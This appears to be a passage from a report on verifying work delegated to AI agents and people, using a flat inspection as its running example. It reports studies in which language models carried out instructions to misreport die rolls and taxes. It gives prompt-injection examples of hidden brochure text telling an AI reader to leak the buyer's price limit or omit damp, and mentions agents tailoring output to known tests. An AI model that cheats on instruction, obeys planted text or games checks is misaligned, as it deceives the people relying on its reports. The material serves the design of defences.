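Tomašev and colleagues propose *contract-first decomposition*, a rule under which a delegator hands over a task only if somebody can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, complex or resource-intensive to check, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each part can be verified with an available check. The delegator can draw up several ways of splitting the task, get estimates for each and keep the rejected versions in case circumstances change.

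Under this rule, the reporting agent might ask the inspector for a photograph of every window and for twelve damp readings at marked points, each with a picture showing the meter's display. It might ask another agent to list every repair over a certain sum in the building's accounts, with page numbers. A verifier can check all of this. Splitting the task also protects the buyer's privacy, because the person who photographs the windows doesn't need to know how much she can spend.

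The rule works less well for open-ended searches. A verifier can confirm that the inspector took twelve readings in the specified places, but would have to repeat the search to confirm that nothing is wrong elsewhere. Replacing "look for problems" with a list of places to look makes the work checkable, but removes the chance of finding a problem that nobody had thought to list.

Splitting a task can also hide a fault that shows only when someone sees the parts together. Fresh paint in the hall, a dehumidifier in a cupboard and a slightly high reading in the bedroom might each pass inspection, but an experienced surveyor who saw all three would suspect a leak. The agent could add a final task of judging the results together, but that judgement is as hard to check as the original request. Splitting can fail on matters of taste too, since a flat can meet its targets for light, noise and floor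 space and still be one the buyer would hate to live in.

Splitting a task also creates more chances to miss a fault. Suppose a report has twenty parts, and each has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that its check misses. If the faults are independent, the chance that the whole report is sound is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, so nearly one such report in five has a hidden fault. Splitting improves reliability only if it improves the checks enough to offset the number of parts.

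People and agents given a small task may not be able to tell what it is for. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a malicious delegator can divide a harmful plan into pieces that look harmless. For example, a burglar could pay one person to photograph a building's locks and another to note when the neighbours go out, and neither would have an obvious reason to refuse.

Tomašev and colleagues describe the rule as a binding constraint, but they have not tested it. Their account of verifiability also leaves room for exceptions, since they accept that open-ended research may have to go to a highly trusted delegatee or require expensive supervision. The flat inspection needs that exception because, although the agent can buy checkable evidence from several parties, it should also pay one surveyor to look around freely and report what worries him.

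### How instructions affect honesty

The wording of a task can lead an agent to be dishonest even when nobody asked it to be. If the buyer tells her agent to "get the biggest discount you can", the agent might exaggerate the damp to the seller, and she would benefit from a lie she didn't request.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments. In the first, 597 American adults saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others gave instructions to a simple program that reported for them.

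Of the people who reported for themselves, 95 per cent were honest. When people had to state which number the program should report for each roll, about 75 per cent asked for honest reports. The share fell to about 50 per cent when people trained the program by choosing one of three sets of examples, and to about 15 per cent when they set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their choices followed almost the same pattern.

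Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by moral cost. Examples and broad goals let people profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. But honesty also fell when people had to write explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected, so moral cost can't be the whole explanation. The figure for the dial depends partly on the scoring, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating. But the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories.

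In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and they did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. Machines were more likely to comply. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 79 per cent of the time. About half of the human agents refused, although complying would have earned them more. The gap was smaller but still clear in a second task, where participants declared earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, while machines carried out about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die task.

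The researchers also tried warnings. In the die task, three of the four models still cheated most of the time after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. Such bans are awkward to use widely because somebody has to write one for each task.

All four models are old, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to how current agents behave. The findings about instructions are less dated because they concern people's choices, although only a few cents were at stake. For the buyer's agent, they suggest pairing any broad goal with a specific prohibition, such as "Report every reading as measured, and never report one that nobody took."

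### Announcing a task or consulting a registry

The reporting agent now has a specification and needs an inspector. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes one way to find one, originally designed for groups of computers working on one problem. A computer with a task announces it, those able to do the work send bids, and the first computer awards the task to the most suitable bidder. Smith demonstrated the protocol on a network of sensors. *Applications of the Contract Net Framework* (Smith, 1980) describes the process as mutual selection, because information passes in both directions and the bidders choose too. For example, an inspector can ignore a job across town, or bid for one by replying that he is free on Tuesday and owns a damp meter.

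Smith's computers had a common purpose, but each commercial bidder has its own. A selfish bidder may bid for everything, keep the most profitable jobs and abandon the rest. Later versions of the protocol discouraged this by setting in advance a price for withdrawing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a delegatee that defaults could pay any difference in price if the delegator has to auction the task again.

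The other approach is a central registry that lists people, agents and tools with their skills, availability and past results. Tomašev and colleagues think such registries are unlikely to scale and prefer decentralised markets with competitive bids. Their objection concerns a market the size of the internet, but a registry of a city's forty licensed inspectors is easy to maintain. Its keeper can check each licence once and remove anyone who loses it. A registry search also reveals less than a public announcement, from which strangers might learn that the buyer is abroad and the flat is empty. The agent could combine the two approaches by choosing five inspectors from the registry and asking only them to bid.

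Records of past work help only if the delegator wants honest work. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues showed participants the past die-roll reports of several agents and let them choose one. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A seller choosing an inspector to reassure buyers would have a similar incentive to choose a lenient one.

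The two sides can negotiate before the delegator accepts a bid. Tomašev and colleagues want the agreement to protect the delegatee as well as the delegator, with compensation if the delegator cancels and a right to renegotiate after unforeseen events. For example, the inspector should get something for his journey if the seller refuses to open the door. In ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, the researcher Samuele Marro describes a project in which pairs of language-model agents negotiated contracts and enforced them as *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that carry out agreed terms automatically. He calls such negotiation "surprisingly feasible" but gives no success rates. He also says that nobody can undermine the enforcement, but this can be true only of events the program can detect. A smart contract could hold the inspector's fee until it receives a signed approval,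 without being able to check whether the wall is damp.

### Comparing expected costs

The lowest bid is not always the cheapest choice, because the delegator also pays for checking and bears the loss from failures that the check misses:

expected cost = price + cost of checking + failure rate × share of failures missed × loss

Take the task of reading ten years of the building's accounts to find out whether owners face a large repair bill. The figures here are invented. A person charges 300 and fails 3 per cent of the time, and a check that costs 20 misses 20 per cent of those failures. An agent charges 5 and fails 15 per cent of the time, and a check that costs 40 misses half of its failures. If L is the loss from a missed failure, then

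person: 300 + 20 + 0.03 × 0.20 × L = 320 + 0.006L

agent: 5 + 40 + 0.15 × 0.50 × L = 45 + 0.075L

The two are equal when 275 = 0.069L, which gives a loss of about 4,000.

| Loss from a missed failure | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 326 | 120 |
| 4,000 | 344 | 345 |
| 10,000 | 380 | 795 |

The agent is therefore the better choice if the worst likely surprise is a share of a new entry system, and the person is better if it could be a share of a new roof. Better checking would affect this choice much more than a cheaper agent would. If the agent were free, the break-even loss would rise by less than 100. If a check at the same cost missed only 20 per cent of the agent's failures, the break-even loss would rise to about 11,500.

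The formula leaves out the cost of redoing work after the check catches a failure. In this example, the check would catch failures in 7.5 per cent of the agent's jobs and 2.4 per cent of the person's. If a person redid each of these jobs at the full cost of 320, the break-even loss would fall to roughly 3,700. The formula also omits false rejections, delay and the cost of arranging the agreement. Tomašev and colleagues point out that for short, predictable tasks of little importance, arranging an agreement can cost more than the task is worth, so the delegator should do the work or have it done without a formal agreement.

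The hardest figures to obtain are the failure rates and the share of failures that each check misses. A delegator can read the price in the bid, but it can learn how often a check misses failures only by testing the check on work whose faults it knows.

### Permission to act

The company that manages the building holds the building's accounts, and it needs to know that the agent requesting them acts for a real buyer. If the buyer gave the agent her password, the company's website could not tell her from the agent or limit what the agent does.

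Websites already have a partial solution in OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one service use another with a person's permission, as when a calendar application reads flight times from an airline. The application receives a *token*, a digital pass that it presents instead of a password. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth was designed around assumptions about human users that do not hold for autonomous agents. Without changes, an agent either reuses the person's own token, which amounts to impersonation, or holds a permanent key that gives it too much access. A newer method issues an *on-behalf-of* token, which names the person and the agent in separate fields, so the website can identify both the agent making the request and the person it represents.

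South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend this approach with a framework of three tokens. One identifies the person, another identifies the agent and can list its abilities and limitations, and a *delegation token* links the two. The person signs the delegation token, which sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how a service can check whether the person has withdrawn it. It can also include an address where services record what the agent did. The framework is a design, and the paper does not measure how well it works in practice.

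How the person expresses the limits also matters. "You may read the building's papers but nothing private" is easy to write, but a language model might misread "private", or text hidden in a document might cause it to ignore the limit. South and colleagues propose having a model translate such a sentence into exact rules, such as read-only access to two named folders. The person reviews these rules before ordinary software enforces them. The researchers acknowledge that a reviewer can miss translation errors, especially when the rules are long. Exact rules are also better for limiting which files an agent can reach than for defining an open-ended task.

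Permissions should become narrower each time someone hands over part of the work. If P stands for the set of things a party may do in this task, then

P(inspector) ⊆ P(reporting agent) ⊆ P(buyer),

and no permission should outlast the one it came from. The buyer might let the agent read the accounts, book visits and spend up to 400 by Friday. The agent would then let the inspector enter the flat between ten and twelve on Tuesday and upload photographs to one folder. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tokens to which each holder can add restrictions before passing them on. They also suggest separate rules on who may pass permissions on at all, since an agent that can do a job well may be a poor judge of who else can.

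Narrow permissions limit the damage when somebody tricks an agent into misusing its valid credentials, which security researchers call the *confused deputy* problem. For example, a seller could hide an instruction in the property brochure for any AI reader to reply with the buyer's highest price. An agent without access to that figure cannot reveal it. But permissions don't ensure that the work is done properly. An inspector who may only upload photographs can still upload pictures of another flat.

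Expiry dates matter because withdrawing permission early does not always work. Tomašev and colleagues want a system to cancel an agent's tokens throughout the chain when monitoring detects suspicious behaviour. Cancellation stops the agent only at services that check whether a token has been cancelled. South and colleagues note that a service could save time by accepting the delegation token without the full login procedure, but it would be less sure that the token is current. Cancellation also does not reverse anything the agent has already done, and the inspector will still know the door code.

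The design also creates a privacy risk. South and colleagues warn that the company that confirms logins could track the buyer's agent across every service it uses. They describe an alternative in which the agent carries signed credentials and shows each service only the facts that service needs.

A valid credential may also fail to show which model is doing the work. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, point out that an agent could build a good reputation under one identity and then secretly switch models. They propose tying the identity to a digital fingerprint of the model and to its usual behaviour, along with time-limited permission from a responsible person. Their security proofs depend on stated assumptions, and the fingerprint changes with every model update, so honest operators would have to renew it often.

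Somebody may later need to find out who did what. *Beyond Memory* (Saboia Moreira and Sweet, 2026) describes a shared notebook for research projects in which every log entry begins with "by: human via agent". The person's name comes from the settings of the software that tracks changes, so the agent does not have to supply it. The same format would show that the buyer requested the accounts through the reporting agent. However, users can edit those settings, so the line is useful among colleagues but weak evidence against someone who wants to deny responsibility. A signed delegation token would be stronger evidence.

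### What agent protocols include

Agents from different companies need common message formats to exchange tasks, permissions and payments. Tomašev and colleagues compared four widely used protocols with the requirements of delegation. The table gives their assessment as of February 2026, and later versions of the protocols may have filled some of the gaps.

| Protocol | What it provides | What it lacked |
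|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | A standard way for models to reach tools and data, which makes uniform logs possible | Built-in ways to narrow permissions, such as to read-only, or to assign liability |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | "Agent cards" that list abilities and prices, task records and status updates | A standard place for proof or signed attestations, and a structured way to agree scope, cost and liability in advance |
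| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Signed *mandates* that authorise an agent to spend money, and a record of who authorised it | Checks on the quality of work, payment held until approval, and a way to recover money already paid |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Standard steps for finding and buying products, with proof that the customer authorised payment | Support for tasks that are not purchases |

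With A2A and AP2, the reporting agent could find an inspector, follow his progress and prove that the buyer had authorised up to 400. But A2A would let the inspector mark the job as complete without any check, and AP2 had no built-in way to make his payment depend on one. The agent's developers would have to write the code linking payment to a check.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest adding a verification policy to each A2A task. The policy would state what evidence the delegatee must supply, who will check it, whether it must be signed and whether approval releases the payment. A delegatee who could not supply the evidence would have to decline the task before starting. For the flat, the policy might require the inspector to supply signed damp readings and dated photographs.

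### From A to B to C

Suppose the reporting agent (A) hires the inspector (B), who is afraid of heights and pays a roofer (C) to look at the loft. A has no agreement with C and may not know that C exists. Tomašev and colleagues would make B responsible for checking C's work. C gives B a signed attestation and photographs, and B sends them on to A with B's own signed statement that C inspected the loft properly.

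A then has to check both the work that B did personally and whether B checked C properly. A can confirm that the signatures are genuine, that the dates fit the visit and that the photographs show a loft. It can also ask whether an independent body has certified B's way of checking subcontractors. But a signature proves only who made a statement, so every signature would still be valid if C had photographed the hatch without climbing through it and B had signed without looking closely.

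A may see even less if B withholds a good roofer's name because the customer might hire him directly. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a formal proof that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification for every agent downstream of it. In the loft case, if A can't verify what B did, it can't be sure that B gave C the right instructions, even if C's signature is genuine.

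If C's work proves faulty, B is liable to A and cannot avoid that liability by blaming the roofer. This protects the buyer only as far as B can pay, and a court may not divide the blame as the agreements do. South and colleagues discuss the doctrine of *apparent authority*, under which a principal can be bound by an agent's act if a reasonable outsider would think the principal had authorised it. If the reporting agent ordered a second survey for 600, the buyer might have to pay despite her limit of 400. A delegation token that showed the surveyor the limit would strengthen her case, because he could have seen that the agent was exceeding it.

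It is still uncertain how courts will apply such doctrines to autonomous agents. South and colleagues cite a case in which Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot had told a customer. The judge treated the chatbot as part of the airline's systems and held the company responsible. That case involved one company and its own chatbot, so it offers little guidance on a chain of independent parties.

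The chain should stop at some points until a person approves the next step. Tomašev and colleagues would stop it wherever an agent will not accept liability for everything downstream, and before any irreversible or high-consequence action. South and colleagues add that a system can require approval for anything its rules neither allow nor forbid. In the flat inspection, the agent should therefore stop before it sends an offer, pays a deposit or spends more than 400. A request to lift boards in the loft must go to the flat's owner.

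Both groups of researchers warn that people who receive too many approval requests will start approving them without reading, so more requests do not necessarily mean more control. Tomašev and colleagues also describe the *moral crumple zone*, in which an organisation places a person in a process to take the blame without giving them real control over the result. A request to approve the offer should therefore reach the buyer while she still has time to refuse, and should include the damp readings, the roofer's photographs and a note of anything nobody checked.

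## Checking the result, the process or the computation

The reporting agent sends the buyer a report with the inspector's readings, the roofer's photographs and a page on the building's accounts. Before the buyer relies on it, a verifier can test the report, examine the record of how the agent produced it, or confirm that the promised software did the work. Most recent technical research concerns the last of these checks, and it is easy to expect too much from it. Proof that a stated computation ran does not show that the specification was right or that the answer is good. If the advertised model misclassified a damp mark as a shadow, the report would be wrong even with a valid proof that the model ran.

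### Tests and fixed rules

In a rule-based check, an ordinary program tests the delivered work against a list of conditions. For the flat, the program could confirm that the report has a damp reading for each of the twelve marked points, that every value lies within the meter's range, and that the repair costs add up to the stated total. Running the program takes almost no effort, although somebody has to write the rules. The check works equally well on output from people, twins and agents.

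Sometimes passing a test is enough to show that a result is correct. Tomašev and colleagues give mathematical proofs and formally verified software as examples of work that a delegator can accept without trusting the delegatee, because a program can check every line. The sum of the repair costs can be checked in a similar way. But passing every rule doesn't show that the damp readings are real, since an inspector who stayed at home could type in twelve plausible numbers. An agent that knows the exact tests can also write a report to fit them. To prevent this, the verifier can keep the tests private, as long as the specification states what they test for.

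Rules can also cause false rejections. An honest report on a flat would fail a rule that requires a photograph of every window if a fitted wardrobe hid one of them. When a report fails a rule, the client should therefore usually ask why before refusing to pay.

### Logs and intermediate steps

A process check compares records of the work, such as files opened and messages sent, with the steps the specification requires and the actions the permissions forbid. Suppose the report states that the owners face no large repairs, but the management company's server recorded that the agent opened only the first 30 of the 90 pages of the building's accounts. The verifier can find this fault from the server's records, but not from the report.

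A pass shows that the record fits the required process. The agent may still have opened all 90 pages and misread them. The record may also be false, so it matters who kept it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that when a company runs an AI model for customers, a signed receipt is only a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. Likewise, the management company's log is better evidence than the agent's own account of what it read.

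A log can at least be hard to rewrite later. A *hash* is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if anyone alters the data. If each entry's hash also covers the hash before it,

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ),

then changing an old entry changes every later hash. An agent that sends its latest hash to the buyer every hour cannot quietly revise the morning's entries in the afternoon, though it could have written a false entry in the first place.

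Agents suit process checks because their software can record every action. A twin's log can show which of the buyer's messages it retrieved, but not whether it weighed them as she would. People leave fewer records, and filming the inspector's whole visit would be intrusive and slow to review. Longer work takes longer to check, and a full log can take longer to read than the report. ARIA says researchers still have to build tools that derive a short, convincing statement from an agent's record of actions.

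### Running the work again

A verifier can check a piece of work by running the original program on the original inputs again and comparing the two outputs. A match is strong evidence that the stated program produced the work from the stated inputs. This is possible for a twin or an agent with a saved state, but the verifier also needs copies of every web page and message the agent received, because the seller may have changed the advertisement since. The rerun takes roughly as much computation as the original work and repeats any mistakes the program makes consistently.

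Two runs of the same computation can also give different results even when nobody cheats. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most language models add numbers in an order that depends on the type of chip and how many requests it is handling. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. When two candidates for the next token are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and then all the text that follows.

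*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models produce the same text on different GPUs, using three models, four sets of problems and three types of NVIDIA GPU. The models always chose the most likely token, which should make the text repeatable. Depending on the model and problem set, 31 to 100 per cent of problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types. A verifier that required an exact match would have rejected much honest work. Some differences also arose because one model's standard instructions contain the date, so runs on different days started from different inputs.

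One remedy is to make runs identical. *EigenAI* (2026) does this partly by requiring a single type of GPU. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text quickly, compares it with a repeatable run and goes back to correct any mismatch. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of additions in the layers that do most of the arithmetic. Across their twelve combinations of model and problem set, only one problem still gave different text. They tested chips from one manufacturer, and nobody has yet shown that the method gives identical results across manufacturers.

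Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, tolerate small differences instead. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, using random numbers that a computer generates from a starting value called a *seed*. Each candidate token gets a total,

total = model's score + T × random number,

where T sets how much chance matters, and the highest total wins. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they get the same random numbers, so a disagreement must come from rounding or from a change in the model or its settings. The verifier measures how far the provider's token falls below its own first choice. More than 98 per cent of tokens agreed exactly. Averaged over 300 tokens, the gap separated honest runs almost perfectly from runs of a compressed model that a provider might substitute to save money.

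This rerun can take less computing time than the original because a model often processes a finished text three to five times faster than it writes one. Small deviations are harder to detect when honest providers use different GPUs. The verifier also needs a copy of the model, and companies that keep their models private won't supply one.

Karvonen and colleagues warn against relying only on fingerprints of a model's internal values. A provider could write any text, run the promised model over it and send matching fingerprints. The check would show that the model could have processed the text, but not that the model wrote it.

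### Narrowing a dispute to one step

In *refereed delegation*, two workers run the same computation, and a referee steps in only if their answers differ. The referee can be far less powerful than the workers, so the buyer's laptop might be enough. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI models, adapting a protocol that Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published in 2013.

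Suppose both workers simulate the building's heating for a million steps, and each keeps a hash of the simulation's complete state after every step. They start from the same state and finish in different ones, so at some step their states first differ. The referee asks both for their hash after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the first difference comes later; otherwise, it comes at or before that step. The referee can then discard half of the steps and search the rest in the same way. If the states first differ at step 618,034, the search goes as follows.

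| Round | Compare hashes after step | Result | Steps left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Same | 500,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | Different | 250,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Different | 125,000 |
| 4 | 562,500 | Same | 62,500 |
| 5 to 20 | The midpoint of what is left | Same or different | 1 |

Twenty rounds are enough because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The referee then obtains the state just before the disputed step, checks it against the hash that both workers gave, and carries out that step. An honest worker cannot lose, because any state it agreed to is correct and the referee's result will match the next state it reported.

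Saving a hash after every step is slow for a large model, whose state can fill many gigabytes. In Verde, the workers therefore save a limited number of checkpoints and rerun only the disputed stretch, with checkpoints closer together. With 100 checkpoints per round, three rounds are enough to find the disputed step among a million, since 100³ is a million. A further search within that step finds the first operation where the workers' results differ. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

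Honest workers must get identical results, so Arun and colleagues also fixed the order of arithmetic. This increased the running time of a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) by 98 per cent. Two workers together therefore use about four times the computing time of one ordinary run.

The guarantee depends on at least one worker being honest. If both return the same false answer, there is no dispute for the referee to settle. If they return different false answers, the referee exposes one as false and accepts the other. Workers in the same data centre may also share a fault. Both workers need to be paid for doing the same work and for answering the referee. A stake can make a false answer costly.

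The method suits agents, twins and simulations with saved inputs. Two inspectors who disagree about a wall can narrow their dispute to one damp reading, but the wall may have dried out by the time a third person repeats it.

### Proving that a program ran

A cryptographic proof removes the need for a second worker. The provider publishes a *commitment*, a fingerprint that fixes the model's parameters without listing them. It then runs the model, expresses the computation as equations and produces a proof that the computed values satisfy them. The verifier checks this proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

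A fairly short check can cover a long computation because most of a language model's work consists of large sums. The *sumcheck protocol* reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to a claim about a single value, in n rounds. In each round, the provider sends a short polynomial and the verifier answers with a random number, which sets the next claim. A false claim survives a round only if two different polynomials of degree d happen to agree at that number, and they can agree at no more than d points. If the verifier chooses from F numbers, the chance that a false claim survives every round is at most

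n × d / F.

For a sum of about a million terms, n is 20. With d = 3 and the roughly 2¹²⁴ numbers available in the system described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the chance is below one in 10³⁵. Other parts of a complete proof add small risks.

The main obstacle has been the provider's cost of producing a proof. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues put it at 10,000 times the cost of the computation or more. Solberg, who works for the company MoonMath.ai, reports 41 to 50 times. One GPU took 92.5 seconds to prove a text of 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters, at a cost of 6.4 cents. The proof was about 140 megabytes, and one processor core checked it in 19 seconds without the model's parameters.

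That proof covers a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because proofs need exact arithmetic. This version and the ordinary one had the same most likely next token at 86.3 per cent of positions. Whole-number versions of two other models scored within 2 points of the originals on standard tests.

The verifier must get the commitment from a source other than the provider, know the full prompt (including any hidden instructions), and contribute to the random seed. The equations must also cover where the answer stops, or a provider could cut the answer short and still pass. Sable suits only public models, because about 19,000 proofs would reveal a private model's parameters. Solberg describes FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic that hides the parameters of a much larger model, but by default each proof checks only one token.

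For small jobs, checking a proof can take longer than redoing the computation. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), a proof for one block of a model took 41 seconds to produce and 0.18 seconds to check, while running the block again took 0.09 seconds. A verifier with its own copy of the model would save time by rerunning the block.

A provider can save money by proving only a random sample of the computation. If a fraction σ of the parts is faulty and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding a fault is

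1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

If a verifier checks 20 random samples of the work, a provider that skips half of it escapes detection about once in a million attempts, but one that skips 5 per cent escapes 36 per cent of the time. Song's design uses this kind of sampling, and its default guarantee covers only faults that affect at least half of the computation. Lowering that threshold to a tenth of the computation takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, about 6.6 times as many. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a proof that a verifier can check in 12 milliseconds, but it discloses only the values along a path through the network.

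Training takes much longer to prove. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving one step of light fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a thousand steps would take between one and three days.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well the finished model performs rather than proving the training run. The trainer commits to the model before an auditor chooses the test texts, so the trainer cannot tune the model to them. The trainer then proves the model's score on those texts. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof does not show which data trained the model.

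The same order would strengthen the test of the buyer's twin on old inspection reports. The twin's provider would commit to the twin before the buyer revealed her verdicts, then prove how many of them the twin matched.

### Attested secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to read or alter. The chip hashes the program, then signs the hash and the output with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The verifier compares this hash with the hash of the program it expected. If they match and the chip is sound, the expected program produced the output.

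Xia and colleagues describe secure hardware as fast, and its protected area can also keep the buyer's finances private. Song objects that the verifier must then trust the manufacturer's keys and software and the chip's resistance to eavesdropping, and that the check is tied to particular GPUs. ARIA considers secure hardware practical today but weaker than cryptography, and suggests it for lower-stakes interactions.

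Attestation can cover twins and agents, and a camera or damp meter with a suitable chip can sign its own readings. The signature identifies the program but doesn't show whether its judgement is sound. If the seller's brochure contains a hidden instruction to leave out the damp, an agent on secure hardware may obey it, and the attestation will still be valid.

### What a valid proof leaves out

Rerunning, refereed delegation, cryptographic proofs and secure hardware all check whether a stated program produced an output from stated inputs. The inputs may still be false. Song notes that FlashProve-Next does not protect the truth of results from outside tools, which for the reporting agent include the inspector's file. The specification may also be wrong. If it calls for damp readings a metre above the floor but the damp has risen only half a metre, the report can miss the problem even if every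 reading is genuine and every computation is correct.

A proof that the provider ran the advertised model is valuable when substitution is likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that the advertised model overlooks damp in 10 per cent of the photographs that show it, and a cheaper substitute overlooks it in 30 per cent. If the provider uses the substitute for 2 per cent of jobs, the average miss rate is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 30, or 10.4 per cent, and a perfect proof would reduce it to 10 per cent. If the provider always used the substitute, the proof would reduce the rate from 30 to 10 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent depends on the advertised model's accuracy, which somebody has to measure separately.

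### Evidence from people and places

The inspector's visit cannot be rerun from a saved state or turned into equations, so the verifier has to rely on traces of it. Photographs are the easiest to collect. A photograph of the bedroom wall may come from another flat, an earlier year or an image generator, and the date and place stored in the file are easy to edit. A camera that signs its pictures makes later editing detectable, but somebody can still use it to photograph a fake image on a screen. A genuine photograph can also mislead by showing a dry corner of the room when another corner is wet.

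The reporting agent can make old pictures harder to reuse by sending the inspector a random code when he arrives and asking him to film it in each room, next to something specific to the flat, such as the view from the window. A forger could add the code to old footage, so the video is evidence of a recent visit but not proof. The check works better if the agent also waits until the inspector arrives to choose some of the places to film, for the same reason that Liang and colleagues' auditor waits to choose the test.

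Location data is weaker evidence. Software can report a false position, and satellite positioning indoors is often too imprecise to tell one flat from the one above it. Even a correct position shows only that the phone was in the flat, not that the inspector carried out the inspection.

A signed sensor reading shows which device produced a number, but not whether the inspector held the meter against the right wall or whether the meter was accurate. For the boiler, the building's system twin is a second source to compare with the reading.

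The closest equivalent to a rerun is a second visit by somebody who hasn't seen the first results. Repeating the whole inspection doubles its cost, but a sample is cheaper. Suppose the first inspector invented 4 of his 12 damp readings, and a second inspector measures 3 of the 12 points at random. The chance that she picks at least one invented reading is

1 − (8/12 × 7/11 × 6/10) ≈ 75 per cent.

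If he invented only one, it falls to 25 per cent. The buyer should choose the points after the inspector submits his readings, so that the inspector can't measure those carefully and invent the rest. A difference between the two inspectors' readings still needs interpretation, because weather, heating or a dehumidifier can change a wall within days. Agreement may also mislead if fresh paint hid the same stain from both inspectors.

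For the flat, a sensible combination of checks would be:

| Part of the inspection | Suitable check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness and sums in the report | Fixed rules | Every required item is there and the totals are right | Whether the items are true |
| Reading the building's accounts | The management company's log, then a search for each quoted figure | The agent opened the pages and the figures appear in them | Costs that the accounts omit, and pages the agent misread |
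| Writing the report with the promised model | A rerun with a shared seed for a public model; secure hardware or a cryptographic proof for a private one | The promised model processed these inputs | Whether the model recognises damp, and whether the inputs are genuine |
| Simulating the heating | Refereed delegation between two independent providers | The result is correct for this simulation, if one provider is honest | Whether the system twin matches the real pipes |
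| The inspector's visit | Film with a fresh code and a view specific to the flat | Somebody was probably there that day | How carefully he looked |
| Damp readings | Second measurements at random points | The sampled readings hold up | Damp at points nobody measured |
| The loft | The roofer's film, and a second visit if the roof could be costly | The roofer probably entered the loft, and a second person agrees with him | Rot behind boards that nobody may lift |
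| The twin's answer about the kitchen | A log of the messages it used, then the buyer's own answer | The twin had relevant evidence and predicted her view correctly | Its answers to questions she hasn't checked |

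## Making honest work and honest checking pay

Second visits to the flat are expensive, so the buyer will pay for one only occasionally, and the inspector knows this. Whether he climbs into the loft depends partly on what he would lose if somebody checked, and the chance of a check depends on what the verifier earns from it.

### The audit condition

Let w be the inspector's payment, c the cost of doing the job properly and S his stake. Let p be the audit rate, which is the chance that somebody audits the job, and d the detection rate, which is the chance that an audit finds a fault. If the inspector stays at home and invents the readings, he saves c, but with probability p × d he loses both his payment and his stake. On average he earns

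honest work: w − c

invented readings: w − p × d × (w + S)

Honest work pays at least as well when

p × d × (w + S) ≥ c.

Suppose w is 50, c is 30 and the buyer audits one job in five. If audits detect every fault, 0.2 × (50 + S) must be at least 30, so the inspector must put up a stake of 100. If audits detect only half of all faults, the stake rises to 250. At that detection rate, if the inspector can afford only 100, the buyer would have to audit two jobs in five.

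If the buyer pays on delivery and can't recover the money, w drops out of the condition and the two required stakes rise to 150 and 300. Holding the payment until after the audit therefore reduces the stake needed.

False rejections weaken the incentive because they penalise honest work too. If f is the chance that an audit wrongly fails a sound job, the condition becomes p × (d − f) × (w + S) ≥ c. With d at 0.5 and f at 0.1, the stake has to be 325. Out of a profit of 20 per job, an honest inspector would then lose an average of 7.5 to false rejections, and might turn the work down.

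### Stakes that shrink

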